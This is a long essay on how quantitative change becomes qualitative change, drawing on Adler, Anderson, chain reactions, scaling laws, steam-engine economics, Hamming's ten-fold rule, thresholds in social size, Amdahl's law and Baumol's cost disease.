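| Superficial difference in kind | One thing lacks the property because it lies on the other side of a threshold in some underlying quantity | Find the quantity and the threshold | Ice, water and steam, which differ in how their molecules move |
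| Radical difference in kind | One thing lacks the property, and no underlying difference in degree accounts for it | Look for something in the make-up of one that the other lacks altogether | Humans and other animals, in Adler's view |

A single property is enough to make a difference in kind, as having a backbone separates vertebrates from other animals. Adler says that finding more such properties makes us surer of the difference but doesn't make it larger.

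He admits that he hesitates to give a second example of a radical difference, because he expects somebody to find an underlying difference in degree in anything he might pick from physics or the rest of biology. He thinks humans are the exception because they have concepts. A child who hears that a kindergarten is a place where children play and learn can use the word before ever seeing one, and he believes no chimpanzee will ever learn a word from a description. He argues that concepts can't be physical, because they are universal and everything physical is particular. Economos doesn't accept this. A word in the abstract isn't a physical object, but people say it by making particular sounds, and in the same way they can think about universals through particular brain states.

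In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007 reprint), a lecture from August 1967, Adler names a result that would change his mind. He proposes Alan Turing's conversation test, in which a questioner types to a hidden person and a hidden machine. If the questioner could only guess which was which, that would show that matter can think and that the human difference is superficial. Repeated failures by machines would only make it more probable that the difference is radical. Adler expected an answer within 50 to 150 years. Language models now converse on almost any subject, and in short trials questioners often take them for people. By Adler's own rule, this counts against him, although a few minutes of typing is an easier test than the open-ended conversation he had in mind.

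Economos has broader complaints about the scheme. A man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference in kind may be less impressive than it sounds. Radical differences could also turn up everywhere, since every object occupies a place that no other object does, and nothing lies halfway between occupying exactly that place and not occupying it. Adler could rule out such properties as irrelevant, but Economos sees a further problem. A glass of water has a temperature and a single molecule has none, because physicists define temperature only for collections of molecules. The difference in kind may therefore depend on how we describe things.

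Differences in arrangement are also awkward for Adler's definition. A watch's parts can tell the time only once they are assembled. No obvious quantity crosses a threshold during assembly, so by Adler's definition the difference between the watch and its loose parts looks radical, though nobody thinks a watch contains anything immaterial. He could count "degree of organisation" as a quantity, but then it is hard to see what wouldn't count as one.

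### Telegraphs, farms and calculators

The scheme works well on the optical telegraph (the French towers with movable arms) and the phone. Each tower had fewer than a hundred usable arm positions and passed on two or three signals a minute. That is about a quarter of a bit per second, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. A line a hundred times faster would carry 25 bits a second, enough for text at the pace of a good typist but far too slow for a voice. Another hundred-fold gain would bring it to 2,500 bits a second, which is enough for speech, since military radios have carried intelligible speech at 2,400.

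So a hundred-fold gain in signalling speed leaves the telegraph a telegraph, but two such gains in succession give it enough capacity to carry speech. This is a superficial difference in kind that rests on a difference in speed. Speed is only part of the explanation, though. Someone also had to invent the microphone, and making the towers faster would not have produced one.

Foraging and farming differ in how much people depend on plants they manage, and no clear threshold separates the two. Many foragers burn undergrowth to encourage useful plants, and some replant the tops of the yams they dig up, so the degree of dependence can fall almost anywhere between the extremes. At the farming extreme, some crops also depend on people, which is new. Maize can't scatter its own seed and would soon die out if farmers stopped planting it. In the ancient Middle East, wheat and barley took a thousand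 years or more to reach a similar dependence, as plants that held on to their ripe grain slowly became more common in the fields.

Adler's categories are least helpful with a fast calculator and a general reasoner. A calculator that adds a trillion times faster still only adds. A general reasoner can take a question that nobody has stated as a sum, such as why a bridge fell down, and work out which sums to do. If the reasoner runs on a computer, everything it does consists of elementary operations much like the calculator's, and it needs a great many of them. But a calculator with operations to spare doesn't start to wonder about bridges. It needs a different program, so the two machines differ mostly in organisation, like the watch and the bag of parts. (Whether a superintelligence would in turn differ in kind from human reasoners is a further question.)

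### More is different

"Superficial" is an unfortunate word, because it suggests that these differences don't matter much. *More Is Different*, a 1972 *Science* article by the physicist Philip Anderson, is the classic argument that they do.

Anderson accepts that large pieces of matter obey the same basic laws as the particles inside them, but he denies that anyone who knows those laws can work out from them what large systems will do. His first example is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen flips through the base and back tens of billions of times a second, so on average the molecule has no top or bottom. The same quantum laws would in principle let a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms flip into its mirror image, but it never does. Living things make sugars with only one handedness. Chemists need to know which one, and they cannot derive it from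 laws that treat left and right alike.

Larger systems are harder still. By the late 1920s physicists had the quantum laws that govern electrons in metals, but it took them until 1957 to explain superconductivity, in which some metals carry current with no resistance. The explanation needed a new idea, that electrons in a cold metal can pair up and move together.

Anderson argues that scientists need new concepts to explain large systems, and that chemistry is therefore more than applied physics. He does not claim that a crystal contains anything beyond its atoms and the forces between them. Adler's radical difference requires such an extra ingredient. Anderson's examples don't support it, because each is a superficial difference in kind that needs its own science.

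Anderson's claim that new concepts are needed even when the basic laws stay the same supports the smartphone argument a little, because people who extrapolate with today's concepts could miss a great deal. But a good student can learn the explanation of superconductivity in a few weeks, even though physicists took decades to find it. A future that people couldn't foresee for Anderson's reasons could still be explained to them.

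He ends by citing Marx on quantity and quality, then retells a joke in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money.

### The heap

Hemingway's answer resembles an ancient puzzle. A heap of 10,000 grains of sand is still a heap after one grain is removed, and surely one grain can never make the difference between a heap and something else. But if that is true every time, then after 9,999 removals the single remaining grain is a heap. The puzzle is traditionally credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, as is a similar one about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

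Hegel took the puzzle of the heap seriously. He thought the person who keeps answering "still a heap" as each grain is removed forgets that insignificant losses add up. That is true, but we still can't tell from it which answer was wrong.

Modern philosophers disagree about whether removing a single grain can turn a heap into something that isn't one. Timothy Williamson argues that one particular grain does make the difference and that nobody can know which. Kit Fine holds that "heap" permits many acceptable cut-offs. Some grain makes the difference at each cut-off, but no single grain does so at all of them. Others treat truth as a matter of degree, so that "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each removal. They all accept that 10,000 grains piled together are a heap and one grain isn't.

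Two things can differ in kind even when there's no sharp line between them. No single harvest marked the start of farming, but a city that lives on wheat still differs enormously from a band of foragers.

The smartphone story can lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that a large difference between the ends must have involved a leap. The schoolteacher sees only 1820 and the phone. Somebody who lived through the years between would have met the electric telegraph, the telephone, the radio and the pocket calculator, and might never have felt that the world had become a different one. Some of those steps may have been leaps, but we can't tell which from the schoolteacher's astonishment.

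### A working test

A technology's change in degree counts as a change in kind when people's existing description of it no longer predicts what it does or is used for. This test is more useful than asking whether anything immaterial is involved or exactly where a threshold lies, and we can apply it without settling either question.

We can tell a difference in degree from a difference in kind by asking what well-informed people would have expected before the change if they had been told only how much the relevant number would rise. A blacksmith in 1750, told that one worker would eventually make 1,400 times as many nails, would have predicted a lot of cheap nails holding planks together. He would have been right, so the change is one of degree. An operator on the French telegraph, told that signals would travel 10,000 times faster, would have expected the army's dispatches to arrive sooner.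 He wouldn't have expected a woman to ring her father and ask how long to boil an egg. The change is one of kind because his description of the telegraph as a way for the state to send coded messages no longer covers what the technology does or who uses it.

Light is a mixed case, because it still does what it always did but people have also found new uses for it. A householder in 1800 who heard that light would become 45,000 times cheaper would correctly expect brighter evenings, but might not think of floodlit football or of lamps left on all night in empty offices.

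Whether a change counts as one of degree or kind depends on how we describe the technology, as Economos would expect. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a theory that treats both telegraphs and telephones as channels carrying a certain number of bits per second. Using that description, the operator could have calculated that a fast enough line would carry speech, and the telephone would have looked like a change in degree. The description therefore has to be one people held before the change. If we can choose it afterwards, we can get either answer, just as Engels could always find a node.

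## How more of the same produces something new

Engels held that every threshold is exact and that only experiment can find it. People have since worked out why many thresholds exist. A rising quantity can produce something new by passing a critical point, by outgrowing another quantity, by making a use cheap enough to be worthwhile, or by completing a set of parts that do little until all of them work. A forecaster needs to know which of these to expect, because the clues to where the next threshold lies are different for each.

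### Critical points

Suppose 1,000 people catch a new infection and each passes it to 0.9 others on average. The next round has 900 cases, the one after it has 810, and the twentieth has 1,000 × 0.9^20, or about 122. If the infection were just 22% more contagious, so that each case infected 1.1 people, the twentieth round would have 1,000 × 1.1^20, or about 6,727.

| People infected by each case | New cases in round 20 | New cases in round 100 | Total over the whole outbreak |
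|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 818 | 366 | 100,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,220 | 2,705 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6,727 | 13.8 million | No limit |

The table assumes there is always somebody left to infect. If each case infects R others and R is below 1, the total can't exceed 1,000 / (1 − R), however many people live in the country. If R is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing until it runs short of people who can still catch the disease.

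The change at 1 is hard to see in the early rounds, although the outbreaks at 0.99 and 1.01 become very different later on. A doctor counting patients could easily mistake one for the other, since their twentieth rounds differ by only about 400 cases.

A nuclear reactor follows the same arithmetic. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, but in a small pile of uranium too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked graphite bricks, many containing uranium, and counted neutrons as the pile grew. Fermi predicted from those counts that the reaction would sustain itself at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th, and the next day the reaction sustained itself.

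The last layer was much like the one before it, so this is a nearly pure case of "more of the same". Fermi could still predict the threshold because he had a theory of the reaction and measurements from just below the critical point. Without the theory, 50 layers of bricks that had done nothing would have seemed a good reason to expect nothing from the next ten. Most piles of material do not have a critical point. Doubling a heap of TNT, for example, roughly doubles the energy of the explosion, and no amount of TNT will start a nuclear chain reaction.

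### Strength and weight

Galileo explained in 1638 why nobody could make a giant by enlarging a man. The strength of a bone or muscle depends on the area of its cross-section, while the weight it carries depends on the volume of the body. If a body becomes 100 times larger in every dimension, its strength rises 10,000-fold (100^2) but its weight rises a million-fold (100^3), so every square centimetre of bone carries 100 times the load.

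An ant that can hold up eleven times its own weight, including its own body, would collapse if it were 100 times as long, because its legs could hold up only 11% of its new weight.

In his 1926 essay *On Being the Right Size*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane made the point with the giants from an illustrated *Pilgrim's Progress*. They were ten times as tall as a man, so their bones carried ten times the load per square inch. A human thigh bone breaks at about that load, so Haldane concluded that the giants would have broken their thighs every time they took a step. He also noted that a mouse can survive a fall down a mine shaft that would kill a man, because a small animal has much more surface per gram to catch the air.

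As a body grows, its strength and weight both increase smoothly, but weight increases faster and eventually exceeds what the body can support. If the strength available is a × L^2 and the strength needed is b × L^3, where L is length, they are equal when L = a/b, and a larger body of the same shape falls down. Elephants avoid this by having a different shape, with thick legs that they keep fairly straight.

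Greater size can also make a task possible. In the 1830s some critics doubted that a steamship could carry enough coal to reach New York. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel saw that the drag on a hull grows roughly with its surface, while the space for coal grows with its volume. Suppose a ship needs twice as much coal as it can hold. A ship twice as long, with the same proportions, needs four times as much coal but can hold eight times as much, which is exactly enough. Brunel's *Great Western* reached New York in April 1838 with about 200 tons of coal left. The *Sirius*, a smaller ship that had set out four days earlier, arrived just ahead of it with nearly empty bunkers.

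### When a use becomes worth paying for

A technology can also gain a new use without any change in what it does. People start using it for that purpose when its price falls below what the use is worth to them, as happened with the steam engine.

Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698 could lift water only a short distance, and its boilers were prone to bursting. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was safer but wasted more than 99% of the heat in its coal. Horses or a water wheel did the same work for less nearly everywhere except at coal mines, where an engine could burn small coal that nobody would buy.

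The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that early Newcomen engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the work a one-horsepower engine does in an hour. John Smeaton's improved version used about 18 pounds in the 1770s, and James Watt's engine, which condensed its steam in a separate vessel, used about 9. The last column of the table is calculated with horses costing 2 pence per horsepower-hour and excludes the price of the engine.

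| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Share of heat turned into work | Coal price below which it beats horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, about 1730 | 45 lb | 0.4% | 8 shillings a ton |
| Smeaton, 1770s | 18 lb | 1% | 21 shillings a ton |
| Watt, from the 1770s | 9 lb | 2% | 41 shillings a ton |

Coal cost roughly 5 shillings a ton at the pit and perhaps 30 in London. On these figures, a Newcomen engine paid at the mine and nowhere far from it, whereas Watt's engine could pay in the middle of London. Samuel Whitbread's brewery there installed one in 1785 to replace the horses that turned its mill. (Watt had also needed to find a way of making the engine turn a wheel, which he managed in 1781.)

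A smooth fall in price can therefore lead to a sudden rise in use, but only if many people have about the same limit on what they will pay. For example, a thousand mill owners might each switch to an engine once its weekly running cost, which falls by 20% a year, reaches their limit. If their limits all lie between 9 and 10 pounds, they all switch within six months of each other. If their limits are spread between 1 and 100 pounds, the last owner switches more than twenty years after the first.

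Steam in Britain was closer to the slow version. It took until around 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, to supply about as much power as water.

Early locomotives burned at least as much coal for the work they did as a good Watt engine, so falling coal use doesn't explain them. Weight had kept steam off the rails, because Watt's engines used low-pressure steam and were large enough to need their own buildings. Richard Trevithick used high-pressure steam in a much smaller engine, and in 1804 his locomotive pulled ten tons of iron and about 70 men for nearly ten miles in south Wales, though it broke the rails. By 1829 Robert Stephenson's *Rocket*, which weighed about four tons, could reach nearly 30 miles an hour.

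Someone who followed coal use from 1712 to 1800 would have correctly expected cheaper pumps and more mills. They would have had little reason to expect railways, because those depended on an engine's power per ton of its weight, which hardly mattered for pumping out a mine.

### When all the parts are good enough

IBM's Simon, released in 1994, had a touchscreen, email and a calendar, and could make phone calls. It weighed half a kilogram, and its battery lasted about an hour when talking. IBM's partner BellSouth sold around 50,000 of them. The iPhone of 2007 did much the same things, but it weighed about a quarter as much and its battery lasted for hours.

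No single advance separates the two. Batteries, screens, processors, memory chips and mobile networks had all improved separately, often for use in other products. Satellite positioning improved almost overnight in May 2000, when the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal. The error, which could be as large as 100 metres, fell to more like 10 or 20 metres, accurate enough to place a user on the right street. Once phones had accurate positioning, a fast connection and a way to add programs, a company could build an app that sends a stranger's car to the user's door.

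A small improvement in every part can make a large difference to the whole. Suppose a product needs six parts, and each independently has a 50% chance of being good enough. The chance that all six are is 0.5^6, or 1 in 64. If the chance for each part rises to 90%, the chance for the product is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Each part has become less than twice as likely to work, and the product 34 times as likely. (Some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in AI models may have a similar explanation.)

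The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, while 1,000 make 499,500, so a hundred-fold increase in technologies gives about 11,000 times as many pairs. Most of those pairs, such as a piano and a bicycle, are worthless. But the number of worthwhile pairs could still grow quickly, and people who know each technology well may not think of combining them.

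This is probably why nobody in 1820 could have predicted the schoolteacher's phone as a whole. Anyone who tried would have had to imagine improvements to the lamp, the post and the pocket portrait all at once, along with several things that did not exist yet.

### Hamming's ten-fold rule

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, argued that a ten-fold change in a technology usually brings fundamentally new effects. A common illustration is walking at 4 miles an hour, driving at 40 and flying at 400. Each increase in speed changed where people could live and whom they could visit. If the rule holds generally, a hundred-fold gain should bring at least two rounds of new effects.

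In the lecture slides *Learning to Learn*, Hamming (2004) gives one reason to expect more of the same to produce something new. When manufacturers moved from hand work to machines, they replaced screws and bolts with rivets and welding, and designers changed the products to suit. He says it has rarely been practical for a machine to make exactly what people made by hand, so mechanisation means making an equivalent product. The wire nail, which is cheaper than a blacksmith's nail but grips less well, is a good example, though it also shows that the new effect can be small.

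The computer scientist Daniel Reed offers a more modest version in his blog post *Two, Five, Ten …*. He argues that a ten-fold gain is enough to persuade people to move their programs to a new kind of machine, a five-fold gain might be enough, and a two-fold gain is not, because moving is expensive and the old machines will soon improve by that much anyway. Ten is roughly where the benefit exceeds the trouble of switching, so the factor could be much smaller for something easier to switch, such as a brand of light bulb.

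Other writers put the number far higher. Kevin Kelly, in the post *Zillionics* on his blog The Technium, quotes the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall as saying that in our experience a trillion-fold difference always makes a qualitative difference. Hall compares, for example, the weight of a dust mite with that of an elephant, and the thickness of a business card with the distance to the Moon.

The digits of pi are a problem for both. Archimedes had worked out pi to 3.14 by the third century BC, and by 2025 computers had calculated about 300 trillion digits. That is a hundred-trillion-fold gain, or fourteen ten-fold steps. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory steers spacecraft between planets with 16 digits, so the first step, from 3 digits to 30, covers everything an engineer is likely to need. Hall could reply that the calculation has become a different sort of undertaking, since it now fills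 racks of disks, but the other thirteen steps haven't changed what people use pi for.

Hamming's rule works when there is a threshold inside the range that the change crosses, and fails when there isn't one. We can put this roughly in numbers. If thresholds come on average once in every factor of k, a gain by a factor of F should cross about

ln F / ln k

of them. With one threshold in every factor of ten, a hundred-fold gain crosses two. With one in every factor of a thousand, it crosses two-thirds of a threshold, so it would often cross none. If there were only one in every factor of a trillion, the expected number would be one-sixth. Nobody knows k for technology in general, and it surely differs between speed, price and digits of pi.

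For some quantities we can look up the thresholds instead of guessing how common they are. A vehicle a hundred times faster than a jet airliner would travel at 55,000 miles an hour. On the way it would pass the speed of sound, the 17,500 miles an hour that keeps a satellite in low orbit, and the 25,000 that lets a spacecraft leave the Earth for good. Isaac Newton understood in the 1680s that a cannonball fired fast enough from a mountain would circle the Earth, but nobody put an object into orbit until 1957.

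Gains also run out. Hamming's slides describe growth with the equation dy/dt = ky(L − y), where y is the level a technology has reached, L is its limit and k is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential while y is small and slows as y approaches L, which gives an S-shaped curve. A technology can improve another hundred-fold only if it has reached no more than 1% of its limit. Newcomen's engine turned about 0.4% of its heat into work, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert a little over 60%, a gain of about 150-fold. No engine can turn more than 100% of its heat into work, so this measure will never rise a hundred-fold again.

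Hamming adds that a new invention can start another S-curve near the top of the old one. Continued progress then depends on an invention that can't be identified by extrapolating the old curve.

### Villages that outgrow their customs

Thresholds are harder to test in societies, because nobody can add people to a village in controlled steps. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro (2000) nevertheless argues in *The transition from quantity to quality* that a society's structure changes in kind when some quantity, usually population, reaches a certain level. He thought his colleagues had neglected this mechanism, which Hegel and Engels had described in general terms.

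Quarrels are one reason to expect such a threshold. In *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar (2022) cites observations of the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Serious disputes broke out every three or four months at waterholes with 30 to 50 people, and every two or three weeks at those with 100 to 150. At the middle of each range, about three times as many people had about six times as many disputes. The number of possible pairs of people rises about ten-fold, from 780 among 40 people to 7,750 among 125, so disputes increased faster than the number of people but more slowly than the number of pairs.

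Dunbar's main evidence is a comparison, across 25 small-scale societies, between the size of the group people lived in and the share of adult deaths due to violence. Among hunter-gatherers, the share rose by about 0.77 percentage points for each extra person. At that rate, the share would be 39% at 50 people, although Dunbar describes it as around half, and 100% at roughly 130. A camp that size could not last, so people split up well before reaching it.

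Farming villages didn't follow the line, and some held 200 people or more. Dunbar found that larger villages were more likely to have recognised leaders, men's clubs and customs that bind people together, such as feasting and dancing. He thinks these institutions let villages grow past a series of "glass ceilings", sizes at which they would otherwise have had to split.

The result for hunter-gatherers is fairly strong for so few societies, but the evidence for the ceilings is weak. Dunbar describes the farmers with a curve that has six adjustable numbers, fitted to 14 societies. A fit that good would turn up about one time in eight even if village size made no difference. He notes that a cubic curve would fit the farmers perfectly in a smaller data set, but that set has only four societies, and a cubic curve can be drawn through any four points with different group sizes. A third set, with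 16 farming and Plains societies, gives better support, but the clubs might have allowed villages to grow, or large villages might have had enough men to form clubs.

Dunbar also reanalysed Carneiro's 1967 figures on 44 societies and about 60 institutions, from craft specialists to law courts and conscription. He sorted the societies into three clusters.

| Average community size | Average number of institutions |
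|---|---|
| 92 | 10 |
| 471 | 35 |
| 1,213 | 41 |

Dunbar sees a step at about 300 people, where the number of institutions rises above 20, and another at about 1,000, where temples and professional priests appear. His clustering method can divide even a smooth trend into groups, so the clusters alone don't prove that either step is real. But archaeological evidence also suggests that larger communities develop new institutions. On the Taraco Peninsula in Bolivia, villages around 1500 BC usually split when they reached about 170 people. By 1000 BC a quarter of them had more than 400, and soon afterwards a new religion arrived, with sunken ceremonial courts, trumpets and incense burners.

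The peoples of the North American Plains lived in small bands for most of each year and gathered in camps of about 1,000 for the buffalo hunt. In the camps, men's societies acted as police and punished hunters who scared the herd away too early. When the camp broke up, the policing largely stopped. The people were the same, so the change can't have come from new ideas or a different culture. It may have come from the hunt as much as from the size of the camp, since one impatient rider could ruin the hunt for everybody.

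People can also see a threshold ahead and refuse to cross it. The Hutterites, a Christian farming people in North America, split their communities at around 150 to 170 members because they think larger ones would need laws and a police force. Splitting requires somewhere to go, which was central to Carneiro's theory of the state. *The Making of Knowledge* (Chernela, 2025) describes Carneiro's stay in the 1950s with the Kuikuru of Brazil, who fed themselves on about four hours' work a day and could have supported a much larger village, yet had no strong central government. Carneiro concluded that people with empty land around them flee from wars, and that states form where mountains, deserts or neighbours prevent them from fleeing. A rise in population therefore leads to a new kind of society only under certain conditions, and Chernela notes that critics complained Carneiro never defined those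 conditions well enough to measure them.

Some crowded places with barriers to leaving did not produce a state. Chacon et al., in *From Chiefdom to State*, give the example of the Apa Tani of north-eastern India, whose crowded villages sit in an enclosed valley but remain independent of one another. They conclude that crowding and barriers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to form. *Reconsideration of a Reformulation*, a critique of Carneiro's later work, adds the example of the Mae Enga of New Guinea, who won wars and took land but never formed a chiefdom because their society was split into competing clans. It accepts that population size matters, and attributes the Yanomamö's failure to form a chiefdom in the Amazon partly to their small population, along with a small territory, low production and the lack of any belief in stronger leaders.

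It isn't obvious whom to count as part of a society. According to *Two Metaphors and a Myth*, early farming villages were never really independent, because their members belonged to larger networks of kin and neighbours. If so, a village of 150 might have been part of a society of several thousand. In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Singh and Glowacki (2022) question the common assumption that everybody lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands until about 12,000 years ago. Some groups may have passed these thresholds long before farming.

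### Writing, money and larger states

Thresholds might also exist at the scale of kingdoms and empires. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for them in Seshat, a databank that codes historical societies century by century. Their sample covers 30 regions and 285 polities, which are politically independent societies ranging from villages to empires. It begins in the Neolithic and stops before each region industrialised.

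The databank's compilers had condensed 51 variables into nine features, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds the scale along which the polities differ most, then a second scale that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. The first scale accounts for 77% of the variation and is something like overall complexity, since all nine features raise it. The second accounts for 6%, and polities score higher on it if they have more writing, texts and money relative to their population and territory.

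As the first score rises, the second falls, rises and falls again, whereas it would stay flat if size and record-keeping always grew together. Shin and colleagues infer that polities grow mainly in size up to a "Scale Threshold", at about −2.5 on the first score. They then improve their writing, money and administration faster than they grow. Past an "Information Threshold", at about −0.5, size grows faster again.

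Japan's Kansai region is one example. It scored −0.57 in AD 400, just short of the Information Threshold, and 0.20 a century later, when its rulers were starting to register and control commoners directly. By 600 it scored 1.64. It had a national treasury and a script from China, and its dominant clan controlled a much larger area.

Of the American societies in the sample, only Cuzco, under the Inca, passed both thresholds, and it kept records on knotted cords. Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies stayed too small to need writing because they had few animals that could carry loads and none that could carry soldiers. The explanation is attractive, but the sample leaves out the Aztecs, Teotihuacan and the Maya. The Maya would be an especially good test because they had full writing but lived in fairly small kingdoms.

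The way the databank scores its features could also produce part of the pattern. Once a polity has full writing, its writing score can rise no further, but its population and territory can keep growing. Size would then seem to take the lead again at the top of the scale even if record-keeping had nothing to do with it. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this saturation might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. They also say their main results come from inspecting graphs, and describe the thresholds as porous.

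Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, describe a 2019 *Nature* study that used Seshat, the same source as Shin and colleagues, to argue that complex societies came before gods who punish wrongdoing. Other researchers found that most of the relevant entries were missing and that the study had counted them as evidence that societies had no such gods. Leaving those entries out reversed the result, and the journal retracted the study in 2021. Shin and colleagues avoided this mistake by filling gaps with a standard statistical method, but they still depend on the same coding of patchy evidence.

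Population may not be the main driver either. Ringen, Martin and Jaeggi (2021), in *Novel phylogenetic methods reveal that resource-use intensification drives the evolution of "complex" societies*, argue that the main driver is more intensive use of land and other resources. They also doubt that complexity is one thing, and prefer to treat it as a network of features that affect one another. If they are right, there may be no single number we could track to predict when a society is about to change.

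Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, estimates that the largest polity has grown ten-million-fold in 12,000 years, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* counts six main transitions in his account, beginning with the move from foraging bands to farming settlements. That is one transition for every fifteen-fold increase, which is close to what Hamming would predict if his rule applied to population. But Carmel chose what to count as a transition, and a different list could give one for every five-fold increase or one for every thousand-fold.

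The starting point of a hundred-fold increase seems to matter more than its size. A settlement that grows from 50 people to 5,000 passes both steps that Dunbar sees in Carneiro's data, and its people will probably need officials, courts and priests that their ancestors did without. India has more than 1.4 billion people, about 140 times as many as Sweden's roughly 10 million. It also has many more languages and an extra layer of government, but a Swede who moves there will find a parliament, a tax office, police and courts, and will know what each is for.

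## Why a hundred-fold gain can change little

A door-to-door trip from London to New York might take 12 hours, seven of them in the air. A plane a hundred times faster would cross the Atlantic in about four minutes, but the passenger would still spend five hours on trains, in queues and waiting for a suitcase. The whole trip would be only 2.4 times faster.

The five hours on the ground are a bottleneck, a step that has not improved and so limits the gain from the steps that have. A large gain can produce something new by crossing a threshold, but a bottleneck can make a gain of the same size hard to notice.

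### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who designed large computers at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would often bring disappointing results, because some parts of a program have to run one step at a time. Engineers now write his argument as a formula. If work that took up a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, and the rest stays the same, then

total gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

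The denominator is the new time divided by the old time. The unimproved steps still take 1 − p of the old time, and the improved ones now take p/s of it.

| Share of the work that improves | Total gain if it becomes 100 times faster | Total gain if it becomes 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 10,000 | None |

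Making half the work a hundred times faster roughly doubles the speed of the whole. A second hundred-fold gain in the same half adds only another 1%, because that half already takes almost no time.

Amdahl's law correctly gives the gain on an existing job, but it leaves out the new jobs that people often take on. In 1988 John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors. They had given it much larger problems, and the part that had to run one step at a time hardly grew as the problems did. The airline passenger could similarly go to Sydney, which would take only eight minutes longer to reach than New York on the faster plane.

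### Weak links in an economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to all the tasks that go into a country's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food and one waiter can't serve many dinners. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links, and some call this reasoning "O-ring theory", after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

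If Y_i is the amount done of each task and the weights a_i add up to 1, the usual formula for total output is

Y = (Σ a_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1/2 both outer exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (Σ a_i / Y_i)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, the kind of average that gives a car's overall speed on a trip with fast and slow stretches. If every Y_i starts at 1 and tasks with a combined weight of p then improve s-fold, output becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). This is Amdahl's law, except that p is a share of costs instead of time.

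The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a lower σ of 0.3 for the US economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US output. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 1/2, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. At 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% if that work is a third of the economy. Even if the infinitely productive tasks made up 95% of the economy, output would grow to only 3.6 times its current level.

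These numbers are low partly because "nothing else changed" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing useful afterwards. If there are as many of them as there are physical workers, and they all become equally good at physical work, the same formula gives a gain of about 48% instead of Jones and Tonetti's 19%. That is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

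The figure for software also depends on what people buy now. A calculation made in 1800 from the share of income households spent on candles would have missed floodlit football. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat a tractor as a new way of tilling soil. We can therefore use their method to estimate how much more of the present output we would get, but we learn little from it about uses that nobody pays for yet.

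### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol, working with William Bowen, noticed that wages rise even in industries where productivity grows slowly. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as musicians did when he wrote it, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, makes concerts more expensive relative to factory goods even though the musicians are no less productive than before.

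In an imaginary country, people want one haircut for every shirt, and half the workers make shirts while the other half cut hair. Shirt-makers then become a hundred times as productive. People still want one shirt per haircut, so most shirt-makers retrain as barbers, until only one worker in 101 makes shirts. People end up with 1.98 times as many shirts and haircuts as before, which matches Amdahl's law for p = 50%. A haircut now costs as much as a hundred shirts, and nearly all spending goes on haircuts, so another hundred-fold gain in shirt-making would hardly make anyone richer.

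DeLong's butlers are a real case, since one cost an average worker as many hours' wages in 1997 as in 1895. Computing may be the equivalent of shirts. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can do an enormous calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. In a talk with the same title, Jones showed that information technology's share of US output has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985. There are far more computers, but each unit of computing has become so cheap that the total value of computing has barely grown faster than the rest of the economy.

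### Jones's forecasts

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, the car, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay, asks what somebody in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. They might well have expected most workers to become obsolete and the economy to change beyond recognition.

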